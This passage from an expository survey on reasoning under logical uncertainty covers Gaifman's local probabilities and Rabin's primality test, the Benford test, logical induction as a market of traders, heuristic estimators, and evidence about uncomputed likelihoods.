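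Using "and", "or" and "not" freely takes more computation as the stock of sentences grows. Fifty basic sentences give 2^50 rows, or about 10^15. In general the agent must also determine whether any row satisfies all the known constraints, a problem for which computer scientists know no efficient method. If the agent instead treats every combination as a separate sentence, it can check the four requirements quickly, but its probabilities may contain conflicts that a few lines of elementary logic would expose. An agent with a small stock can combine sentences freely, but one with a large stock has to risk missing some of these conflicts.

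### Testing whether 2^400 − 593 is prime

Gaifman's main example is the number 2^400 − 593, which has 121 digits. Checking every possible divisor up to its square root would take about 10^60 divisions. The computer scientist Michael Rabin had developed a much faster test that can prove a number composite but only provide evidence that it is prime.

Call the number n. The test picks a random whole number a, called the base, between 1 and n − 1. It then raises a to the power (n − 1)/2 and takes the remainder on division by n. The number passes if the remainder is 1 or n − 1. (For numbers that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, the test needs some extra squaring steps, but 2^400 − 593 leaves 3.) A computer can do this in a few hundred multiplications by squaring repeatedly and keeping only remainders.

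A prime always passes the test. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime, then a^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The test's result, x, is the remainder of a^((n − 1)/2), so x² also leaves a remainder of 1. This means n divides x² − 1, which equals (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product divides one of the factors, so x is 1 or n − 1. Any other result proves that n is composite, although it may not reveal a factor. For example, 2^45 leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 91, so 91 is composite.

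A composite number can also pass with some bases. For example, 91 passes with base 10 because 10^45 leaves a remainder of 90 when divided by 91. Rabin proved that any composite number passes with at most a quarter of the bases. The probability that it passes ten tests with independently chosen bases is therefore at most 4^-10, or about one in a million.

People often report such a result by saying that the number is prime with an error probability of 4^-10. But 4^-10 limits the probability that the number passes if it is composite, and the question is how probable it is that the number is composite if it passes. To get from one to the other, the agent needs a prior. The odds form of Bayes's rule shows how:

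P(composite | passes) / P(prime | passes) = [P(composite) / P(prime)] × [P(passes | composite) / P(passes | prime)]

About one in 277 whole numbers near 2^400 is prime. Gaifman needs only the cautious assumption that the prior probability of being prime is at least 1/1000, which makes the prior odds in favour of "composite" at most 999 to 1. A prime is certain to pass, so the last ratio is at most 4^-10. The odds after ten passed tests are at most

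999 × 4^-10 ≈ 0.00095 ≈ 2^-10

The probability of error is therefore about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times 4^-10. After fifty passed tests it is about 999 × 4^-50, or 2^-90, and the prior no longer matters in practice.

The prior matters a great deal when it is very small. Suppose a source supplies one prime for every billion composites. If its composites pass each test as often as Rabin's bound allows, a number that has passed ten tests is still composite with odds of about 950 to 1. For the same reason, a cryptographer who receives a number from an opponent should not rely on the test's average behaviour.

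A coherent agent could not do this calculation, since its prior would have to be 0 or 1. The local algebra allows a prior of 1/1000 because the stock contains no proof that the number is prime or that it is composite. This can be true even when the stock includes Rabin's theorem and the results of ten exponentiations, which together take a few thousand lines. The method therefore gives a clear meaning to calling a particular number "probably prime", which is puzzling if probability only describes things that could have turned out differently. Current software can prove that a number of this size is prime, but the reasoning is still useful for larger numbers.

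### Where the starting probability comes from

The four requirements permit a prior of 1/1000, but also 0.9 or 0.00001. Gaifman chose 1/1000 by judging that 2^400 − 593 resembles other numbers of its size. The theory does not supply this judgement, and other facts in the stock can change it.

Mersenne's number, 2^67 − 1, illustrates this. About one in 46 numbers near 2^67 is prime. But a theorem about numbers of this form implies that every prime factor of 2^67 − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134. This rules out 3, 5, 7 and most other small primes, which are the most likely factors of an arbitrary odd number. Taking this into account raises the estimated probability that the number is prime to roughly one in five. An agent that adds the theorem to its stock should therefore become much more confident that the number is prime, even though the number is composite.

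Treating mathematical objects as typical members of a class can also fail badly. The equation x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, as Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century (with a gap that others later filled). But if cubes were scattered at random with their actual density, it would almost certainly have infinitely many. An agent that knew only the density of cubes would therefore be nearly certain that solutions exist, and its probabilities could still satisfy every requirement of a local algebra. Gaifman's method can detect a conflict with what the agent can deduce, but it doesn't prevent the agent from relying on a bad analogy.

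### The inscribed stones and the price of a computation

Savage's difficulty was that the standard theory assigns no value to a computation. Gaifman argues that the effort of computing should be treated the same way as the effort of an experiment. Suppose someone has carved the digit that Savage's bettor needs on a stone a day's walk away. The bettor can find out the digit by walking to the stone or by spending a day computing. Either way, the bettor starts with the same uncertainty, takes a day to get the answer, and has the same use for it. If we can use decision theory to judge whether the walk is worthwhile, we should be able to use it to judge whether the computation is.

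In a local algebra, the agent can estimate what a computation is worth before running it. Suppose a bet on 2^400 − 593 pays $10 if the number is prime and loses $1,000 if it is composite, and the agent's prior for "prime" is 1/277. Without any tests, the agent should refuse the bet. If it instead runs ten primality tests and accepts only if the number passes them all, it has a 1/277 chance of winning, for an expected gain of about 3.6 cents. The probability that the number is composite and passes anyway is at most about one in a million, so the expected loss is at most about 0.1 cents. The option of testing is therefore worth about 3.5 cents, and the agent should test if the electricity costs less than that.

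Gaifman's claim that the two kinds of ignorance are on a par concerns an agent who does not know that their beliefs imply the answer and has to decide whether finding out is worth the resources. One might object that someone who has never seen the stone has consistent beliefs and merely lacks a fact, while someone who gives the wrong digit a positive probability holds beliefs that contradict the definition of pi. Gaifman accepts that mathematics has a special status, and warns that the way we discover mathematical truths should not hide their necessity or their role in organising thought. He also accepts that anyone who knows that their beliefs imply something should either believe it or revise the others. His claim requires only that the agent is uncertain and that finding the answer takes resources.

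The remaining practical difference is that a walker usually knows roughly how far away the stone is, while someone looking for a proof may not know whether it will take an hour or a century, or whether one exists. The calculation for the bet worked because ten tests have a known cost. An agent deciding whether to search for the factors of a number would also need probabilities for how long the search would take.

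### Revising by enlarging the stock

As the agent computes, it adds sentences to its stock, and more of its sentences become locally provable. It revises its probabilities by first giving the new sentences probabilities that agree with those it already has, then conditioning on whatever has become provable.

In the table for 97, adding the sentence "5 divides 97" splits the third row into two, and the agent has to decide how to divide the row's weight of 0.75 between them. Of the 38 numbers from 61 to 120 that are neither prime nor multiples of 7, 10 are multiples of 5, so the agent can give about 0.20 to the row where 5 divides 97 and 0.55 to the other. When the agent does the division and finds a remainder, it deletes the row where 5 divides 97 and rescales, which raises the probability of "97 is prime" from 0.25 to about 0.32. This last step is ordinary conditioning, but splitting the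 row requires a new judgement because the agent's old probabilities did not cover the new sentence.

Conditioning on a sentence means dividing by its probability, which must therefore be above 0. Suppose Mersenne was certain that 2^67 − 1 is prime, and so gave "2^67 − 1 is composite" probability 0. This conflicted with none of his other beliefs, because his stock contained neither factor. Adding Cole's multiplication to the stock provides a local proof that the number is composite. Conditioning on this result means dividing 0 by 0, so the new probabilities are undefined. Mersenne can't keep the old probability of 0 either, because the sentence must have probability 1 in the enlarged stock.

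Gaifman compares Mersenne's mistake to a false belief about a distant island. Few known chains of deduction connected the primality of 2^67 − 1 with the rest of mathematics, so Mersenne could hold the belief and still reason soundly about other primes. The size of the number was only part of the reason. As mathematicians extend the known deductions, they find the contradiction and revise the belief. This explains well why a single error did not ruin Mersenne's arithmetic, but it leaves open what probabilities he should have had afterwards.

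An agent can avoid this breakdown by reserving 0 and 1 for sentences that its stock refutes or proves, and giving every other row of the table positive weight. This is possible because a finite stock has only finitely many rows. If Mersenne had given "composite" a probability of 0.01, conditioning on Cole's multiplication would have raised it to 1.

The precaution also lets the agent allow for mistakes in its computations. Suppose an assistant always reports "composite" when a number is composite, and does so by mistake once in a thousand times when the number is prime. If the assistant reports that 2^67 − 1 is composite, the probability of "composite" rises from 0.01 to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.91. A second independent report of the same quality would raise it above 0.999. Rabin's test with base 2 would not have helped Mersenne, because every number of the form 2^p − 1 with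 p an odd prime passes it, whether the number is prime or composite. A randomly chosen base shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite with a probability of at least 3/4.

The precaution does not extend to the axioms, because the agent uses them in its local proofs and so gives them probability 1. The logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a small set of logical laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction. An agent with Frege's laws as axioms could have had valid local probabilities as long as Russell's argument was outside its stock. Once the stock includes the argument, the agent can prove both a sentence and its negation, so both must have probability 1. But their probabilities must also add up to 1, so no assignment is possible. The agent must give up an axiom, and neither the four requirements nor conditioning determines which one.

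### Certainty that depends on the context

In the last part of his 2004 paper, Gaifman argues that subjective probabilities and beliefs shift with context. If so, a probability of 1 need not be a permanent commitment. A mathematician can take a lemma for granted while using it to prove a theorem, then treat it as doubtful the next day and check its proof. Both attitudes are reasonable, but no single set of probabilities describes both.

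Mersenne's case then looks less like a failure of Bayes's rule. He treated his list of primes as given while he drew consequences from it. Someone who asks whether the list is right has moved to another context, where "2^67 − 1 is prime" has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 and conditioning works as usual.

This matches how people behave, but a program also needs a rule for when to stop treating a sentence as given and what probability to give it then. A contradiction in the stock is one obvious signal, but the agent may have relied on the false sentence for years before finding it, and the contradiction may point to many sentences at once. The agent cannot calculate the new probability from the old ones, because in the old context the alternative had probability 0. It could keep a second set of more cautious probabilities in the background and return to it when needed. Revision would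 then rely on the cautious set, and the certainties would only save effort.

### Measuring incoherence instead of redefining coherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, by contrast, keep full coherence as the standard and measure how far a person falls short of it by the loss a bookmaker could force on them. Larger bets give larger losses, so the measure must scale the loss to the size of the bets. One simple way is to divide the loss by the total of the prizes. If someone gives "odd" and "even" a probability of 0.6 each, a bookmaker can sell them a $1 ticket on each for $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person loses 20 cents on prizes of $2, a rate of 0.1.

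The two approaches agree about this person but disagree about someone who gives each parity probability 1/2. Under Gaifman's requirements, that person has made no mistake if the local algebra leaves out the computation. Under the graded measure, their rate of loss is 0.5, because a bookmaker who knows the digit is odd can buy a ticket on "odd" from them for 50 cents and collect $1. The graded measure can also compare two reasoners who are both wrong about the mathematics, while Gaifman's requirements only classify an assignment as passing or failing.

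However, a reasoner often cannot calculate its own rate of incoherence, because doing so would require the answer it lacks. The rate can also rise even when the reasoner is reasoning correctly. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.22 that 91 is prime, based on the share of primes among the numbers from 61 to 120. A bookmaker who knows that 91 = 7 × 13 can charge the reasoner 22 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 91 is prime, which guarantees the reasoner a loss. The reasoner then checks that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91. Of the 16 numbers in that range that pass this check, 13 are prime, so it raises its probability to 0.81, and the guaranteed loss rises to 81 cents. When it divides 91 by 7 and finds that 91 is not prime, the loss falls to zero. A lower rate at one moment is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

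The measure can still help a reasoner choose a probability where Gaifman's four requirements do not. For example, nothing in a local algebra favours 1/2 over 0.01 for "the googolth digit of pi is odd". If a reasoner assigns this claim probability p, its rate of loss on the claim is 1 − p if the digit is odd and p if it is even. The reasoner does not know which applies, but it can calculate the larger of the two for each p. This worst-case rate is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 0.5.

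## Updating probabilities while the computation runs

Gaifman's agent has to respect every logical relation that it can deduce within its stock of sentences. A designer can instead allow the reasoner's probabilities to conflict with one another at any given moment, as long as they improve while the computation runs. But improvement is hard to define when nobody yet knows the right answers.

### Good's probabilities that change through thought

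The British statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that perfect coherence requires logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit him with an early proposal to relax this requirement for limited reasoners. Good later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change because someone has thought further, without observing anything new. Computer chess was one of his examples. A program that searches four moves ahead may give White a 0.6 chance of winning. If it searches six moves ahead and finds a strong reply for Black, the probability may fall to 0.3, although the position is the same.

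In 1971 Good also distinguished two ideals of rationality, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes as perfect or "type I" rationality and metalevel or "type II" rationality. A type I agent maximises expected value as if thinking took no time or effort, while a type II agent takes both into account. A chess program with ten minutes left on its clock has to reason in the second way, either moving based on the 0.3 or judging that another minute of search is likely enough to change its choice to be worth the time.

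Thinking can also change a probability for bad reasons. For example, a program's probability for a claim might swing at random between 0.6 and 0.3 without any new observation. Distinguishing this program from one that revises its probabilities for good reasons requires questions that nobody can answer in time but for which the best quick guess is known.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, posed such questions by asking whether the first digit is 1 for each number in a sequence that quickly becomes enormous. The first number is 3^3, or 27. The second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), that contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and the later ones are far larger.

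All of these numbers are powers of 3. A number begins with 1 if the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log10(2), about 0.301. For powers of 3, these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with 1. This is a case of Benford's law, which gives the frequencies of first digits in many naturally occurring datasets. Someone who cannot compute the first digit should therefore assign a probability of about 0.301 to it being 1, unless they have found a pattern that does better. A method passes the Benford test if its probabilities approach log10(2) along the sequence while its running time stays within a set bound.

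A programmer could pass this test by writing 0.30103 into the program. The generalised test prevents this by covering every list of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. To define "looks like", let W be any program that quickly selects some of the sentences on the list, and let k(W) be its length in bits. If r is the share of true sentences among the first m that W selects, then r must stay close to a fixed p:

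|r − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m

Here c is a constant that does not depend on W or m. The margin shrinks from about 0.015 × c × k(W) at 10,000 sentences to about 0.0016 × c × k(W) at a million, so no fast program can pick out a part of the list where true sentences are noticeably more or less common in the long run. Tosses of a real coin with chance p of heads would stay within some such margin with probability 1. The paper assumes that the first-digit sentences also stay within such a margin, but nobody has proved it.

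The paper also gives an algorithm that passes the generalised test. To judge a candidate probability for a sentence, it looks for objections. An objection is a short program that picks out a class containing the sentence, where the share of true sentences differs from the candidate. A reply is another short program that narrows the class until the share agrees with the candidate. The algorithm penalises long programs on both sides and returns the candidate that faces the weakest unanswered objection. For the first-digit sentences, a candidate of 0.5 fails because about 0.3 of them are true and no narrowing changes that share. A candidate of 0.3 survives because, if an objection uses a wider class, a reply can narrow it to the sentences about first digits.

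The algorithm calculates these shares from earlier sentences that it has had time to settle. On the first-digit sequence, this evidence arrives very slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of even the third number. The test is therefore a condition on behaviour in the limit, and no physical machine could learn 0.301 from this sequence alone. The paper also leaves open whether any method can both pass the generalised test and have its probabilities for all sentences converge to a coherent assignment.

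### Respecting relations before proving them

Suppose that on any input, a program outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The claims "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" cannot both be true for the same input, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1 even before anyone runs the program. A method that becomes coherent only in the limit can give both claims probability 1 until the run ends.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, ruled this out with a condition on lists of sentences. Take any three lists that a fast program can write out, such that exactly one of the three nth sentences is provably true for each n. On day n, the probabilities of the three nth sentences must add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. (Two smaller conditions require the probability of a contradiction to approach 0, and the probabilities to converge along any quickly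 written list in which each sentence implies the next.)

Under the condition on three lists, if two of the lists contain only contradictions, every sentence on the third must be a theorem, and its probability must approach 1. The reasoner therefore comes to trust any list of theorems that a fast program can write, even if the proofs lengthen too quickly for the reasoner to keep up.

"Inductive Coherence" achieves the property it is named for by changing Demski's prior to draw random programs instead of random sentences. A single short program can print an infinite list of claims, so the reasoner accepts or rejects them all together. But inductive coherence does not require a probability of 0.1 for "this distant digit of pi is a 7". The Benford algorithm learns such frequencies and the modified prior learns logical relations, but in early 2016 it was unclear how to combine them.

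### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share of a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 stands for a probability of 0.3. The reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at the posted price.

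A *deductive process* outputs a growing list of theorems. For Peano arithmetic, the list on day n might consist of every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A one-line theorem may appear only after an immense number of days, because its shortest proof is so long.

A *trader* is a program that issues an order to buy or sell shares on each day n, based on n and all prices through that day. It must compute the order in time polynomial in n (for example, within n^3 steps). The order must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

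Traders may hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. A trader's plausible net worths are those it would have under each labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true. A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worths over all days have a lower bound but no upper bound, so it risks a finite amount for the chance of unlimited gains. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

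A trader can profit even from sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but does not prove or refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten shares of B at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process outputs "A or B", every remaining assignment of truth values makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could exploit the market by repeating the purchase.

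The criterion weakens the Dutch book argument, much as Hacking had wanted. It applies only to bookmakers whose strategies a fast program can carry out, and it allows losses as long as they stay finite.

### How one trader forces a price up

Each sentence in a list states that a certain very distant digit of pi is a 7. One sentence in ten is true, and no fast program can predict which. If the market prices each new sentence at $0.05, a trader can buy one share in each of a thousand sentences for $50 and get back about $100, because each share pays $0.10 on average.

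To exploit the market, the trader must also limit its possible losses. The digits may take years to compute, and until then it remains plausible that every sentence the trader has bought is false. If it bought a share every day regardless, its worst plausible net worth could fall without limit. It therefore holds at most 20 unsettled shares, which cost $1, and buys another only when the deductive process has settled one of them. The first shares to settle may lose, but in the long run one in ten pays, so the gains eventually outgrow any early losses, and the trader's net worth has no upper bound but never falls below a fixed level.

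A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at $0.05. It also cannot keep returning to $0.05, because the trader can choose to buy only on those days. Another trader sells whenever the price is too high. At $0.15, it collects $0.15 per share and pays out $0.10 on average. Similar traders exist for every gap between the price and the true rate, so the price for new sentences must approach $0.10.

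The pool contains traders for every possible rate, so no trader has to be given the right one in advance. A trader that buys at $0.15 because it is programmed with 0.20 as the right price loses $0.05 per share and soon reaches its loss limit.

A simplified market with two traders shows the price moving. At price p, trader A orders a × (0.10 − p) shares and trader B orders b × (0.05 − p) shares, where a negative order is a sale and each multiplier grows with the trader's wealth. The orders cancel out at

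p = (0.10 × a + 0.05 × b) / (a + b)

If a = b, the price is 0.075. Trader A then buys from trader B and gains 0.025 per share on average at B's expense, so a grows and b shrinks. When a is nine times b, the price is 0.095.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any deductive process. Their algorithm works through a list of all the traders and admits more of them each day. On day n it takes the following steps:

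1. It gives each admitted trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget.
2. It adds the orders together, with smaller weights for traders further down the list, so that the combined budget stays finite.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most $1/2^n, whatever turns out to be true.

The last step always succeeds because orders change continuously with price. For a single sentence, suppose the combined order is to buy at $0 and to sell at $1. Then at some price in between, it is to do neither. If the order is still to buy at $1, the trade cannot gain because a share never pays more than $1, and selling at $0 cannot gain because a share never pays less than $0. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

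The combined trader can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1 in total. If some trader in the pool could exploit the market, then with a large enough budget its gains would have no limit, while the others' combined losses would remain finite. The combined trader would then also have unlimited gains, which is impossible.

Continuity also deals with the paradox of a sentence stating that its own price today is below $0.50. If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and everybody should buy. Otherwise, it is false and everybody should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50, there would be no price at which it stopped trading. A continuous order has to pass through zero between buying and selling, so the algorithm can find a price where the trader does neither. In effect, traders see prices only to a limited precision, and whether the sentence is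 true depends on digits beyond that precision.

### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60 forever, a trader could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and make $0.20 each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, because any lasting conflict between them would let a trader profit as in the example of "A or B".

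Demski's prior already had an approximation that becomes coherent in the limit. Logical induction adds good probabilities before the proofs arrive. If a fast program writes out one theorem a day, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. A logical inductor learns relations between sentences in the same way. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven probabilities eventually add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

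The inductor is calibrated in the long run if the share of true sentences at a given price converges. For example, about 80% of the sentences it prices at about 0.8 when they first come up are then true. The share may not converge if sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each group has its own distant digit of pi and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is right for every sentence, but the latest complete group always makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true ones keeps moving from above 90% to below 10% and back. The paper proves a stronger result for sentences spaced far enough apart that the inductor learns whether each one is true before it must price the next. On these, its average error approaches zero.

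If the axioms do not refute a sentence, its price stays above 0 in the limit. Suppose the price fell towards 0. A trader could spend $0.50 on one share when the price drops below 1/2, $0.25 on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but because the axioms do not refute the sentence, the possible payoff from its shares would grow without limit. For the same reason, the price of a sentence that the axioms do not prove stays below 1 in the limit. If the shortest program that prints an unrefuted sentence has k bits, the sentence's limiting price is at least C/2^k for some positive constant C, so simpler sentences have a higher minimum price.

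The conditional probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. These conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for a theory that has B as an extra axiom. On early days the ratio can exceed 1, so the definition caps it at 1. For example, if "A and B" costs $0.12 on day 17 and B costs $0.01, the ratio is 12 and the conditional probability is set to 1.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later prices. In the long run, its present probability for a sentence, conditional on its price for that sentence being above 0.8 a thousand days from now, is at least about 0.8. It also doesn't expect its price to rise or fall on average, since a trader could profit by buying before an expected rise and selling after it. Formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of this self-trust, which makes the result relevant to agents that revise their own reasoning.

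### The conflict with the Gaifman condition

Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic still learns to predict that searches for a contradiction will fail. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is consistent" approaches 0, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. Simply assuming that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction would achieve the first result but not the second.

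The axioms do not prove the general claim "no contradiction has a proof of any length", so a logical inductor's probability for it must converge to a value below 1, even though its probability for each instance of the claim converges to 1. A logical inductor therefore violates the Gaifman condition, and so does any other coherent assignment of probabilities that a program can approximate in the limit.

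This failure matters little to an engineer who relies on calculations of limited length, because the engineer needs only the individual instances, and the inductor assigns good probabilities to those. It does matter for a reasoner that is supposed to become certain of general laws by checking cases, and more computing time does not reduce it.

### Late guarantees and slow prices

These results hold only in the limit. When the price of the nth theorem approaches 1, every such price is above 0.99 after some day, but the result gives no bound on when that day comes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. It could assign 0 to every sentence on day 23 and recover the next day, whereas under Bayes's rule those zeros would be permanent. An observer who has seen a million days of prices therefore cannot tell whether they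 come from a logical inductor.

Mercier and colleagues' objection to quantities that are only limit computable therefore still applies in part. A logical inductor learns patterns well ahead of the proofs, but someone who must act on a particular day does not know whether it has learned the relevant pattern yet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticizes the theory for providing no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

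The algorithm is also slow because it searches for suitable prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. A designer could reduce the computation needed to find prices by admitting only traders that finish within, say, n^2 steps, but the inductor would then learn only the patterns those traders can find.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) cites a result suggesting that part of this computing time is unavoidable. In the paper's market, a seller sets prices for the answers to computational problems, and a buyer looks for mispriced ones. Suppose both must work in polynomial time and the problems ask whether a logical formula has a solution, a question for which no fast general method is known. Then some buyer can gain more than a fixed amount infinitely often, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists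 reject that conjecture, which would make all such problems easy. MacFie's definition of exploitation differs from the one in logical induction, so the result does not transfer directly, but it indicates why a logical inductor spends much more time on its prices than the traders spend on their orders.

### Scoring a method on a class of questions

MacFie approaches the problem through fair bets and considers only questions that some computation can settle. A bet on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute would never pay out, so it is unclear what its fair price would mean. MacFie also argues that a method must be evaluated on the probabilities it assigns to every question in a class, such as "is n prime?" for all n of a given length. If it were evaluated on a single question, the best method would be one with the right answer written into it.

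One way to compare methods is to average the squared difference between each probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. A lower average is better. The scores for the numbers from 61 to 120, 13 of which are prime, are as follows.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always answer 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Always answer 13/60 | 0.17 |
| Check divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, then answer 0 or 13/16 | 0.04 |
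| Also check divisibility by 7 | 0 |

The designer fixes a limit on computation and chooses the method that scores best within that limit. This gives a finite standard usable today, which logical induction lacks, but the designer has to specify how often each question comes up. MacFie notes that if the method must instead do well on the worst question in the class, answering 1/2 to everything is optimal unless the method can solve the whole problem exactly. The framework also does not provide a way to find the best method.

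### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences but does not determine which ones are worth thinking about, so Savage's bettor would still not know whether to compute the digit. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice for agents that are not logically omniscient. In this theory, each hypothesis pairs a recommended action with a predicted reward. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and whose actions deliver them.

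Suppose that each day an agent can either take $3 or guess the parity of a new distant digit of pi and win $10 if the guess is correct. One hypothesis is that guessing "odd" earns $5 on average. Since the digits are unpredictable, about half the guesses win, so this estimate is accurate and the agent should guess "odd" rather than take the $3. Another hypothesis is that a different series of guesses earns $9 on average. When the agent tries those guesses, they also earn about $5, so it stops relying on that hypothesis. The agent must still test it from time to time in case it improves, but the tests can become so rare that they barely affect the agent's average earnings.

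The agent learns from the rewards it receives, so it does not need a deductive process to settle every sentence. But testing hypotheses infinitely often does not limit the time between tests, so the agent may follow a poor hypothesis for a long time before tests support a better one. Oesterheld and colleagues also study interactions among several such agents and characterise the strategies the agents can converge to.

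Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also suggests using logical induction for interaction between programs. In some games, programs can read each other's source code before they choose whether to cooperate. One well-studied program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It treats an opponent whose cooperation is almost certain but unproved the same as one that will certainly defect. If it used a logical inductor's probability that the opponent will cooperate, its confidence could change as it discovers more proofs. Levine offers this as one answer to logical uncertainty. For the reasons above, it remains an open question whether the probabilities would become accurate in time for a particular game.

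### Estimates that respond to arguments

A logical inductor learns from past results, so it does best on sentences from a long list of similar ones. Mathematicians often judge a single claim by the arguments for it instead. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to formalise this practice in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They proposed a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. It treats two quantities as independent until an argument reveals a connection between them.

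Suppose an agent is estimating the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime, for an arbitrary 100-digit number n. About one in 230 such numbers is prime, so the starting estimate is 1/230 × 1/230, or about 1 in 53,000. The first argument is that n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 26,000. The second argument concerns divisibility by 3. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that neither is divisible by 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but it is actually 1/3, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 35,000. Similar corrections for larger primes bring it to about 1 in 40,000.

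No step in this calculation proves that pairs of primes occur at this rate, but each argument improves on the presumption of independence. The estimate also depends on the order in which arguments are presented and on which ones are left out. Someone who wanted a high estimate could present the argument about even numbers and omit the one about 3. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed consistency properties that would help an estimator handle arguments sensibly, and found that no existing candidate had all of them. They left open whether any estimator can accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

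## Weighing a theory before its predictions have been worked out

The methods so far assign probabilities to mathematical claims. In science, the missing calculation is often the one needed to work out what a theory predicts, so evidence can arrive while the reasoner still has only an opinion about how likely the theory makes that evidence.

### An uncomputed likelihood

Suppose h is a new theory of how magma moves under a volcano, and e is a swarm of small earthquakes that instruments have just recorded. The agent gives h a prior of 0.1. A simulation would show how probable h makes e, but it takes weeks to run. Let L be the claim that h gives e a probability of 0.95. The agent gives L a probability of 0.3 and thinks that h gives e a probability of 0.05 if L is false. The rival theories together give e a probability of 0.10.

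The agent can average over the two possible answers to get an effective likelihood:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32

Bayes's rule then gives

P(h | e) = (0.1 × 0.32) / (0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.10) = 0.032 / 0.122 ≈ 0.26

The probability of h therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.26 before anyone runs the simulation. If the agent then runs it and gets 0.95, the probability rises to 0.095 / 0.185, or about 0.51. If it gets 0.05 instead, the probability falls to 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.05.

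An agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities it might have after the calculation, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. If it doesn't, the agent already expects its probability to rise or fall and should revise it now. But weighting 0.51 by 0.3 and 0.05 by 0.7 gives only 0.19. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 are out of date, because the swarm has changed the agent's opinion about L as well as about h. A table of the four combinations shows this.

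| h | L | Before the swarm | Probability of the swarm | After the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.234 |
| true | false | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| false | true | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.221 |
| false | false | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.516 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.122. The rows where L is true now add up to about 0.45, up from 0.30. With the new weights, the average is 0.45 × 0.51 + 0.55 × 0.05, which is again 0.26.

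An earthquake swarm can be evidence about what a set of equations implies. The effect comes entirely from the rows where h is true, since the swarm is much more likely there if h predicts it. The swarm doesn't change the ratio of L to its negation in the rows where h is false. The effect is therefore stronger for a theory the agent already trusts. If the prior of h were 0.99, the swarm would raise the probability of L from 0.30 to about 0.89. Similarly, someone who is sure of Newton's laws but cannot solve the equations can learn what they imply about a thrown ball by watching one.

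### What the average assumes

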